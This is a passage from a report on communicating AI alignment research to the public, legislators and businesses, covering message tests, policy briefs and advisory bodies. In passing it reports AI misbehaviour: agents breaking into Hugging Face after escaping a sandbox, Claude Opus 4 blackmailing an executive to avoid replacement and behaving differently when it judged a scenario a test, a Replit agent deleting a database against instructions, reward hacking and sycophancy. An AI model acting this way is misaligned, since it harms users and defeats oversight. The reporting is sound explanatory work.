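Campaigners usually want to know which of several messages to use. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, for a study by the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State. Each respondent saw 15 different sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. This technique, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them mark everything as important.

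Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores, while people more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second worst in most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

MaxDiff ranks messages against one another, so one has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive. It also can't show that the top message changed anyone's mind, because the test had no control group. Respondents may have chosen statements they already agreed with. The same problem affects a poll in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, for which the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, asked voters which statements by prominent people they found most compelling. Since 71% of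 those voters already had a negative view of how AI would affect society, a warning could do well without persuading anyone.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they don't report how many did. The winning theme, jobs, might not lead people to do either. Participants in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

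Three messages are also a small sample of what could be written on a theme, as the researchers acknowledge. One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It did badly enough to lower the whole theme's average, and without it people would have picked mental health as best and worst about equally often. A better sentence about existential risk might have changed that theme's ranking too. The researchers also have a stake in the result, since they argue in the same paper for campaigns that begin with everyday harms.

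Field's experiment with AI experts suggests that the message readers prefer may not change their opinions more than others do. Readers found Stuart Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing of the four, but it did not clearly change opinions more than the others, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future.

### Warnings from chief executives and a real break-in

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened, showing researchers which passages they liked. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, one in late July and one in August.

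The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, more details of the break-in at Hugging Face became public, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story. Most participants had never heard of the break-in. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that people who might have dismissed future dangers as fearmongering now took them seriously.

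A documented incident may well be more convincing than a prediction by someone who sells the product. But Engagious also made other changes in the script, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanising, and admitting that the risks sound like science fiction. The summary omits the group sizes, the dial scores, the sponsor and whether anyone attended both rounds, so a reader can't tell how large the effect was or how much of it came from the story.

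Nobody reports checking what participants thought had happened, either. Engagious summarises the story as a model escaping its "sandbox", hacking others and engaging in deception. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. METR concluded that the real agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how their test was scored. A participant who pictured a machine at war with humanity may have become worried about a quite different danger from the one OpenAI faced.

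The most useful finding for the legislator is that participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of incidents and a way to switch systems off in a crisis. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures like these than to "more regulation". If larger samples gave the same result, the legislator could argue for her bill without first convincing anyone that AI might end humanity.

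Engagious also played a script by "techno-optimists", and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and economic growth. Unless opponents of regulation wrote that script, the result is weak evidence of how persuasive their best case would be. It would be fairer to invite them to supply their own.

Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face story differ in both messenger and evidence, so the dial groups can't show which mattered. Brodeur and colleagues separated the two by attributing similar texts to either a scientist or a journalist. The messenger affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. But neither messenger had anything to sell, so the result may not apply to a chief executive who warns about his own product. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which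 messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI. Those messages concerned beneficial uses, and they don't help someone speaking about catastrophe, because experts have no consensus on it to report.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed arguments and objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

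In the surveys, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 to a lower one, and 54 stayed in the same range. Among the 15 who said they had heard only a little about the subject before, nine moved up and none moved down. Among the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down.

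This was an unusual audience. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase. Afterwards, 96% agreed. Half of those present did not complete both surveys, and unimpressed people may have been more likely to leave or skip the second one.

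There was also no comparison group. Some people may have raised their answers because of the arguments, and others because they felt the organisers expected it, a possibility Kestin and Soares acknowledge. They asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. People whose opinions had just changed may have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, which would make newcomers appear easier to persuade than they are.

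Average confidence rose too, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sense of "greater clarity". They may be right, but a good speaker can make people more confident without making them better informed. An extra question asking people to summarise the argument and the strongest objection to it would have helped to show whether they understood the issue better or only felt more confident.

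### Why the results seem to clash

Existential risk came last in Seismic's test, but headlines about it raised concern in 2024, and a talk in March 2026 and a news story that August apparently did too. Differences in what the teams measured explain much of this conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages people preferred, while Hoes and Gilardi measured how far headlines moved people compared with a control group. A message that people rank last can still affect them.

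Seismic's respondents chose between messages nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face, when there was no such example to support a warning about losing control of AI. Nobody has repeated the test with the same 18 messages, so we don't know whether existential risk would still come last. People who attend an evening talk on human extinction also may not respond the same way as a panel of paid survey-takers.

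Length may explain some of the difference too. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested pictures and one-sentence messages, including a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no message, 59% after the positive message and 55% after the warning. In May 2024, a different team surveyed a national sample of 3,165 Americans and gave some of them a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. The articles influenced people's beliefs about AI and their support for developing it. But ChatGPT came out between the two experiments, which may also explain the different results. The article on risks was also about everyday problems, such as students who never learn to write, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to an argument about alignment.

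The lack of control groups is another problem. If a campaign had surveyed people in June 2026 and again in September, concern might well have risen even among those who never saw its leaflet, because the summer's news reached everyone. To estimate the leaflet's effect, the campaign would need to subtract the rise in a group that answered the same questions without seeing it.

Little is known about how long any of these effects last. Field lists this among the limits of his survey, and neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Kestin and Soares report following up with their participants. Research on other beliefs shows that lasting change is possible. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the reduction was still there two months later. The AI responded to each participant's own reasons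 for their belief, which a headline can't do.

### A protocol for testing one paragraph

A short description of AI for a general audience might read: "People choose the data, the training and the uses, and lawmakers can set rules for all of them. But training can produce behaviour that nobody intended, and developers cannot yet reliably prevent it." The second sentence is accurate, but it may bring back the helplessness that FrameWorks tried to avoid. A team could test whether it does in about two months.

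In teach-back, doctors check that patients understand a treatment by asking them to explain it in their own words. The team can do the same with about ten people from the intended audience, asking, for example, "How would you tell a friend what lawmakers can do about AI, and what developers can't do yet?" The interviewer shouldn't just ask "Is that clear?", because most people will politely answer yes. If one in five readers misunderstands the text in the same way, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of ten randomly chosen people will reveal it. The team then rewrites the paragraph and tests it on new people, because the first ten have already thought about it.

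**Groups and control text.** The experiment needs three randomly assigned groups. One reads both sentences, one reads only the first, and one reads a text of similar length about something unrelated. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots influence opinions on policy, had its control group chat with the AI about travel. Half of the study's topics concerned people's interactions with chatbots, so using one might by itself have changed what participants thought. A survey about AI has a similar problem, since its questions can start people thinking about AI even if they read nothing.

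Leaving out one sentence at a time also shows which part of a message works. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) adds information instead of removing it. In one study, some participants saw no warning before talking to an AI that tried to change their views, some saw a general warning, and others saw the warning plus information about that AI's specific motives. The researchers measured general trust in AI before and after, as well as opinions on the topic. Writers explaining the weaknesses of safety tests could use the same measure of trust to check whether readers have become more discerning or have stopped believing anything about AI.

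Everyone answers the questions on concern and policy first, because a knowledge question can give away information. They then explain the text in their own words and mark several statements as true or false, such as "A model that passes a safety test will behave the same way in use." Two people score the explanations without knowing who read which text. For the paragraph being tested here, the team should also ask whether people can still influence how AI develops, since less agreement would show the helplessness the team is worried about.

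Before collecting any data, the team preregisters the study by publishing its main outcome, the number of participants and the analysis it will use. Otherwise it could measure ten outcomes and report only the one that showed an effect. Preregistration also makes it harder for a sponsor to drop an unwelcome result without anyone noticing. The main outcome here might be the share of people who mark the statement about safety tests correctly.

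**Sample size.** Suppose half of the control group gets that statement right, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 55%. It accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). With p₁ = 0.50, p₂ = 0.55 and their average p̄ = 0.525, the number of people needed in each group is

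n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. The two terms in the brackets are about 1.384 and 0.594. Squaring their sum gives about 3.91, and dividing that by 0.05² gives roughly 1,565 people per group, or 3,130 for two groups.

Small effects take far more people to detect, because the sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 390 people per group, but a rise from 50% to 52.5% takes almost 6,300. The results for two versions that differ by a single sentence may well be that close, so a team with a limited budget should test a bigger change or accept that it will miss a small effect. By the same formula, Field's experiment, which divided 87 people among four readings, could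 reliably have detected only differences of around 40 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question. His failure to find a clear effect therefore doesn't show that the readings had none.

Three or four weeks later, the team asks all the groups the same questions again without showing them the text. If it expects a quarter of people not to return, it needs to start with about 2,090 in each group to keep 1,565. It should also check whether one group lost more people than another. If the readers who found the paragraph upsetting don't come back, it will look harmless in the follow-up results.

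The team should decide in advance how it will handle a mixed result. If the second sentence improves understanding but makes people feel helpless, the team could keep it, add a concrete example of what a law can require, and test again. If a version of the leaflet wins support for the bill because it leads readers to think that passing a test proves a model is safe, the legislator shouldn't use that version.

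Few people who explain alignment can afford to recruit thousands of participants, and an audience of twenty committee members is too small for an experiment. They can still do the teach-back interviews in an afternoon. Ten interviews may reveal that three people in a row thought "developers cannot yet reliably prevent it" meant that nobody is allowed to switch the system off, though ten is too few to estimate what percentage of readers a text persuades.

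## Getting research to policymakers

Legislative offices receive far more material than their staff can read. Most state policymakers in the United States say they are more likely to skim information than to read full reports, according to *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023). The paper also cites an analysis in which over half of state legislators valued research highly, but fewer than a quarter said they had access to good research. Policymakers may therefore welcome an accurate explanation of an alignment finding, but it has to take only a few minutes of their time.

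### What an office can use

A member of the committee considering the testing bill can change its wording, so she needs to know which clause a finding affects. A member outside the committee mostly decides whether to cosponsor the bill and how to vote, so a page about drafting would waste his time.

A brief's usefulness also depends on the legislative timetable. When Congress returned on 14 September 2026, the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. If a brief about amendments had arrived a week later, it would have been of little use until after the election.

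One way to get the timing right is to let offices choose the topic. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, an American programme, matches researchers with congressional offices that have questions. *Helping Congress get the most from research* (2021) describes its researchers as answering quickly and without lobbying. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that staff in a pilot with ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and other evidence. The most common requests were for reviews of ways to prevent a problem (37%) and summaries of its causes (23%), according to *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*. Staff working on the testing bill may likewise care more about what a law could require than about why models misbehave.

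A one-page brief can cover the decision the office faces, the finding, how confident a reader can be in it, the options, who disagrees, and who funded the research. This example is for the legislator with the testing bill and uses Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

| Part | Text of the brief |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should clause 4 of the testing bill require developers to report separately on tests that a model recognised as tests? |
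| Finding | In 2025 Anthropic simulated a company that planned to replace its AI model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic told the model to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed an executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was a test. |
| Confidence | The gap is large, but it comes from one older model in one artificial scenario, and something other than the model's view of the situation may explain part of it. The result does not show how current models behave in ordinary use. |
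| Options | A: Leave the clause unchanged and accept that some passes will mislead. B: Require separate results for tests with and without signs of recognition, which means more work for developers. C: Pay government testers to design tests that models are less likely to recognise, which costs public money and takes longer. |
| Who disagrees | Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have called for more rigorous research on whether AI systems scheme. Opponents of new rules, including House Speaker Mike Johnson, warn against smothering American innovation. |
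| Who paid | Anthropic ran the experiment on its own model. A public university employs the author of this brief, who receives no money from AI companies. |

The brief leaves out the other 15 models that Anthropic tested and the details of the fictional executive's affair, because the clause doesn't depend on them. It includes the option of doing nothing, since omitting it would implicitly favor new requirements. A writer who prefers one option can recommend it but should label the recommendation as her own.

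The covering email can be even shorter. Scott and colleagues' emails introduced the sender, explained why the topic was timely, gave a link and offered to answer questions. They went out under the researcher's own name so that staff could reply directly. On average, each mailing led to two substantial exchanges, such as a meeting or an invitation to speak at a hearing. Staff may learn more from those conversations than from the page itself.

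### From opening an email to changing a policy

Several field experiments have measured what politicians do with research, though none concerned alignment. For the closest one, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and test what makes an office look at material about AI.

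Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Some told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly identified using facial recognition. Others gave factual information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only introduced the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they emphasised ethical questions or economic and technological competition.

"Engagement" meant clicking a link to further material, or registering for or attending a webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28% and narratives increased it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, and Schiff and Schiff add that this was true regardless of the legislator's party. Opening with a true story or an ethical concern is therefore unlikely to lose the office's attention.

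These percentages are relative to the control group. If 5% of control offices had engaged, for example, a 28% increase would mean only 6.4%. A click also shows only that somebody in the office was curious, not that the legislator understood the material, let alone supported a bill.

The emails went out in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to engage, which may mean that novelty helped. That advantage has probably shrunk now that state legislators introduce more than a thousand AI bills a year. Legislatures with more staff and resources also engaged more, so an email campaign may miss the offices with the fewest other sources of advice.

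Scott and colleagues looked for signs that legislators used what they received. Between spring 2020 and March 2021, they sent up to 75 emails each to 3,034 members of state health committees and their staff, and none to a control group of 1,016. Legislators in the first group wrote 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language. But the team identified research language by keywords such as "data shows", so a post that misquoted a study would also have counted. A similar campaign on alignment could lead politicians to use terms such as "evaluation awareness" more often without understanding them.

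Other experiments measured effects on positions and policies. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) studied a state legislature where a Veterans Caucus staffer briefed legislators one-on-one about randomly selected bills. Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill if they had been briefed on it. One bill had a drafting flaw, and legislators who were told about it in their briefings became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it.

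Information about a bill's details can evidently move votes in both directions. But the briefings persuaded legislators who already leaned towards a bill and not those who were unlikely to support it, so opinion became more polarised. The effects were strongest when the people giving and receiving the information were similar. A briefing on the testing bill will probably turn sympathisers into cosponsors more often than it converts opponents, and may work better if members of both parties trust the person giving it. Large companies also rarely oppose veterans' bills, but some would almost certainly oppose a bill on AI testing.

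*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether telling mayors about research findings changed their municipalities' policies. At a convention for Brazilian mayors, the researchers invited a random 881 of 1,818 to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter avoided jargon, gave the results of several studies and handed out a short brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers phoned municipalities to ask whether they were sending reminders. In the control group 32% were, and attending the session raised the probability by about 10 percentage points.

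Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised adoption by only about 4 percentage points on average. The 10-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no evidence might have worked equally well. Reminder letters are also cheap, easy to introduce and uncontroversial. A mayor can order them without anyone's permission, whereas a legislator convinced that safety tests need changing still has to find a majority.

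In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested how research changed the beliefs of 764 Brazilian officials, most of them mayors. After reading about studies of programmes for young children, about three quarters of the officials changed their estimates of how well such programmes work. They gave larger studies more weight, but less than they should have under a standard model of rational learning. A Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, so its weight relative to the officials' earlier beliefs should have been 11 times as great, but it was only 1.8 times as great. A brief on alignment should therefore explain in words what conclusions a sample can support, because a policymaker who sees "20 runs" and "2,000 runs" may treat the two results as more alike than they are.

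Researchers have also run a trial in the US Congress. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) report in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* that offices that worked with researchers on child and family policy came to value research more as a way of understanding issues. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a lasting relationship with an office, but an office that values research in general may still not act on a particular finding.

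### Sources of advice that last longer than a brief

A brief covers one question, and the next system card will raise others. Legislatures have several ways to keep expertise at hand, which differ in speed, cost and whom they depend on.

| Channel | Speed | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | Some quick responses, some long studies | Worked for Congress under a politically balanced board | $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million today |
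| Technology team at the US Government Accountability Office, since 2019 | Suited to assessments rather than same-day answers | Works for Congress | More than 100 staff |
| British and German parliamentary offices | Weeks to months | Work for their parliaments | Public funding for a permanent staff |
| UK AI Security Institute | Can test a model itself, sometimes before release | Separate from developers, but part of the government and reliant on developers for early access | Salaries above the usual civil service limits |
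| Fellowships | Same day, once the fellow is in the office | Depends on the funder and on the fellow's career plans | Low for the office if somebody else pays |
| Staff courses, such as Stanford's | Prepare staff in advance | Depends on the host and its donors | A few days of staff time |
| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, since November 2026 | Depends on when members organise a briefing | Members choose the speakers, who include developers | Members' existing staff |

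Nobody has compared these bodies on the same set of questions, so several entries on speed and independence are judgements based on how each body works.

The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports, according to Transformer. The heads of congressional committees requested them, and a board of a dozen legislators approved them. Republicans under Newt Gingrich closed the office in the 1990s as part of a push for smaller government. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants Congress to rebuild it so that lawmakers have a good source of information besides the industry. He writes for the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government.

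Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year, and that it would need a different design because committees have lost influence since the 1990s. Frontier models also change too quickly for a long OTA-style study to keep up easily.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, took over part of the OTA's mission. Its technology team started with 49 people and has since more than doubled. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute called it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Expanding the team would probably be easier than founding a new agency, since it already has staff and a budget.

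Germany has kept its parliamentary office for technology assessment, which had a study of generative AI ready six months after ChatGPT's launch. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology specialises in notes of a few pages, which outside experts review before publication. That format suits a member who needs to understand evaluation awareness before a debate. However, neither office tests frontier models.

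The UK AI Security Institute does run them, and its exemption from civil service pay limits helps it compete with developers for staff. But it answers to ministers, so members of parliament need to ask someone else whether the government is handling AI badly.

Fellowships put an expert inside a policymaker's office. Wagstaff (2026) spent two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she worked on machine learning for space exploration, then advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 through a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A fellow like this can read a system card and brief the senator the same day. But fellowships end, and the office may lose its expertise just as a bill reaches a vote. Rutgers (2024) suggests that the most influential go-betweens may be people who already work in government, because they have established relationships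 with policymakers. Zelizer's caucus staffer was one of these people.

Courses reach more people but can't cover models that haven't been released yet. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff. The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship and helps to run a network for more senior policymakers. The network includes trips to San Francisco, where participants learn about the technology largely from the companies that sell it.

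The newest channel is the AI safety caucus, a voluntary group of House members. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that it began on 19 November 2026 with 26 members, seven of them Republicans. Its leaders plan to bring in developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers, and to help members outside the relevant committees contribute to legislation. Scott and colleagues cite some evidence that this could work, an experiment in which policymakers who discussed their proposed bills in a bipartisan group won more support for them. But a caucus can't compel anyone to testify, and developers who accept its invitations will decide how much they reveal.

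Legislators seem to like permanent, independent advice. Everyone interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* rated independent research agencies as the most effective and feasible way to increase the use of evidence in health policy. One wished academics would get in touch more often, so that ideas for bills would come from evidence rather than lobbyists. Kosar suspects Congress is reluctant to hire experts because voters already think it has too many staff.

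### Company briefings and outside money

When a legislature has few advisers of its own, companies provide advice instead. Moran writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. According to Transformer, company-sponsored briefings inevitably reflect the sponsor's interests. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation cited Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but also earns money from the chip sales that Congress may restrict.

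The best argument for company briefings is that the companies have information nobody else has. Only OpenAI could say what safeguards its agents were running with when they broke into Hugging Face, and METR's investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation to check. Speaker Johnson wants Congress to meet with the leading AI executives, and the caucus also plans to invite developers. If lawmakers refused to meet them, they would be writing rules for systems they know only from news reports.

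A legislator can use what companies know without taking all their advice. A company is best placed to say when its monitoring first detected that the agents were online, and records or an outside investigator could later contradict its answer. Asking whether a bill would slow down safety research invites the company to argue for its interests. If she asks this at all, she should also ask an independent researcher and a competitor. Zelizer found that legislators trusted information more when it came from a group of experts with different political views, and a mix of financial interests may help in the same way.

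The problem is less obvious with fellowships, because a fellow works inside the legislator's office and may draft the questions the legislator asks. Critics have said, in Transformer and elsewhere, that these programmes too often have links to the technology industry. A fellow who hopes to work for an AI developer next year has a reason to avoid offending one, even if no company pays her salary.

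Foundations don't profit when a safety bill fails, but they can have strong views about which problems need legislation. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose money came mostly from a co-founder of Facebook, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The foundation was also a leading funder of research on catastrophic AI risk, and critics worried that the fellows would steer Congress towards that risk and away from harms such as discrimination.

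Kosar sees privately funded fellowships, including those funded by industry, as broadly positive, especially when they persuade people with technical skills to stay in government. Without these fellowships, many offices would have nobody who could tell a capability test from an alignment test. Legislators, not funders, decide what to do with a fellow's advice. But Kosar asked why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

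Until it does, an office can apply the last line of the model brief to people. It can publish who pays each fellow and keep fellows from working on bills that would directly affect their funders. It could also ask someone with a different source of income to check any advice that would decide a vote. These steps let colleagues and reporters judge the advice with the same information as the office, and they don't mean that a particular fellow is biased.

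### What moved Congress in September 2026

In mid-September 2026, members of Congress announced new AI bills, planned new groups and pressed their leaders for votes on older proposals. Researchers had spent years briefing congressional offices, but the break-in at Hugging Face and a wave of public warnings are more obvious explanations for this activity. The dates help to distinguish the effects of the break-in from those of the warnings.

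Many of the proposals came before September's warnings, so the warnings can't have prompted them. In June, before the break-in, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would make the largest developers undergo audits and report critical incidents, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The two introduced their Frontier Act in July, and on 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). September's warnings began on the 8th, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

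It may explain why more people paid attention to them. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that the warnings revived existing proposals and that several new bipartisan efforts appeared within a week. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people with knowledge of the talks who say Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. But WLRN lists that bill as revived, so the resignation probably hastened it rather than inspired it.

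Other lawmakers pointed to the incidents. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on a bill they introduced in 2025, writing that hacking by AI agents had removed "lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. On 9 September, two House members cited Hugging Face when they announced a bill on AI agents, and the founders of the caucus cited it again in November.

The reasons lawmakers give in public are weak evidence of what changed their minds. A break-in is a more persuasive reason to cite in a letter than a conversation with a researcher, and private briefings rarely leave a public record. The sources who credited Coxon were anonymous. Congress had also just returned from recess with an election seven weeks away, so some of the activity would have happened in those few days regardless of the summer's events.

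In at least one case, policymakers were alarmed before they were briefed. On 14 September Senator Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks. But expert advice may have mattered earlier, when staff were working out what an audit or an incident report should contain. WBOI's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) notes that a bipartisan House task force reported in 2024, and that leaders of both parties had shown little interest in this and later efforts.

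This sequence fits a theory by the political scientist John Kingdon, whom Scott and colleagues also draw on. Kingdon argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics come together. On that reading, the proposals came from years of specialist work, and the incidents and warnings made the problem urgent. The theory would also fit many other sequences, so this account is plausible but not established. Dated drafts of the bills and interviews with the staff who wrote them would be better evidence of whose advice went into the bills and when.

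Despite the urgency, Congress did not pass a law that month. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson resisted rushed legislation, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The month ended with a voluntary accord between Trump and AI executives.

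The Democrats then won both chambers in November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party's leaders had not decided whether to create a special panel on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own areas of responsibility. Until the party's leaders decide, someone with a brief on safety testing may have to prepare it for several committees, each with power over a different part of the bill.

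## Explaining alignment to businesses

A company can act on an alignment finding without waiting for Congress. A finance director who learns that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions can lower her invoicing agent's payment limit the same day. Few boards will spend an hour on alignment research, but they regularly deal with unapproved spending, faulty work and customers who received bad advice. An explainer can start with one of those problems and then introduce the research term.

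### Three failures in business terms

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to change nothing. A manager can compare this to an employee who exceeds her authority, though the comparison understates the problem, because an agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices, and the same fault may affect other companies that use the same model.

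The most useful question to ask a supplier is what the agent could still do if it ignored its instructions. "We tell it to follow your payment policy" is a weak answer, because the agent may not follow an instruction, as METR found with o3. "Its account cannot approve payments above $500" is a much better answer. Security specialists call this principle least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires.

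Code that passes its tests but doesn't work is an example of reward hacking. The model is like a builder who knows exactly what the inspector will check, does those parts well and skimps on the rest. The company ends up paying for code whose faults its customers discover. An engineering manager can ask how the supplier checks for this, and can keep some tests hidden from the model.

Researchers use the term sycophancy for an AI assistant's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for this reason, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. In customer service, a sycophantic assistant might agree that a customer is owed a refund because the customer insists on it, and the company may then have to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong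 information about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Nobody showed that sycophancy caused that error, but a customer misled by a sycophantic assistant could also argue that the company is responsible for what its chatbot says.

| Failure | Research term | Business consequence | Person responsible | Question for the supplier |
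|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its permissions | Out-of-scope action, a form of misalignment | Unapproved payments or lost data | The manager whose process it runs, with the head of security | What could the agent still do if it ignored its instructions? |
| Code passes its tests without working | Reward hacking | Customers find the faults, and the company pays for the work twice | Head of engineering | How often did the model exploit the tests, and how did you check? |
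| An assistant flatters customers | Sycophancy | Refunds the company doesn't owe, and complaints about bad advice | Head of customer service | How often does it abandon a correct answer when a customer objects? |

### What executives know and fear

The fourth column is only a suggestion, and many companies haven't settled the matter. IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) reports on an IBM survey of executives in Europe and the Middle East, in which 98% said their company had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked who was responsible for harm caused by an agent, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer.

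In a survey of 1,001 American IT executives for the software company Workato, three in four thought IT leaders would be held responsible if an AI agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer (UAI Notícias, *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA*, 2026). Six in ten said IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their company.

IBM and Workato both sell products for managing AI, so they benefit when executives feel unprepared. Their figures are also easy to misread. Four in five executives told IBM that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, but Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* notes that this is not the share of companies that had a data breach. An earlier IBM study, reported in ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes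 decisions with incomplete information*, found an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in a year. The study counted anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct, and classed 17% of incidents as severe, or about nine per organisation.

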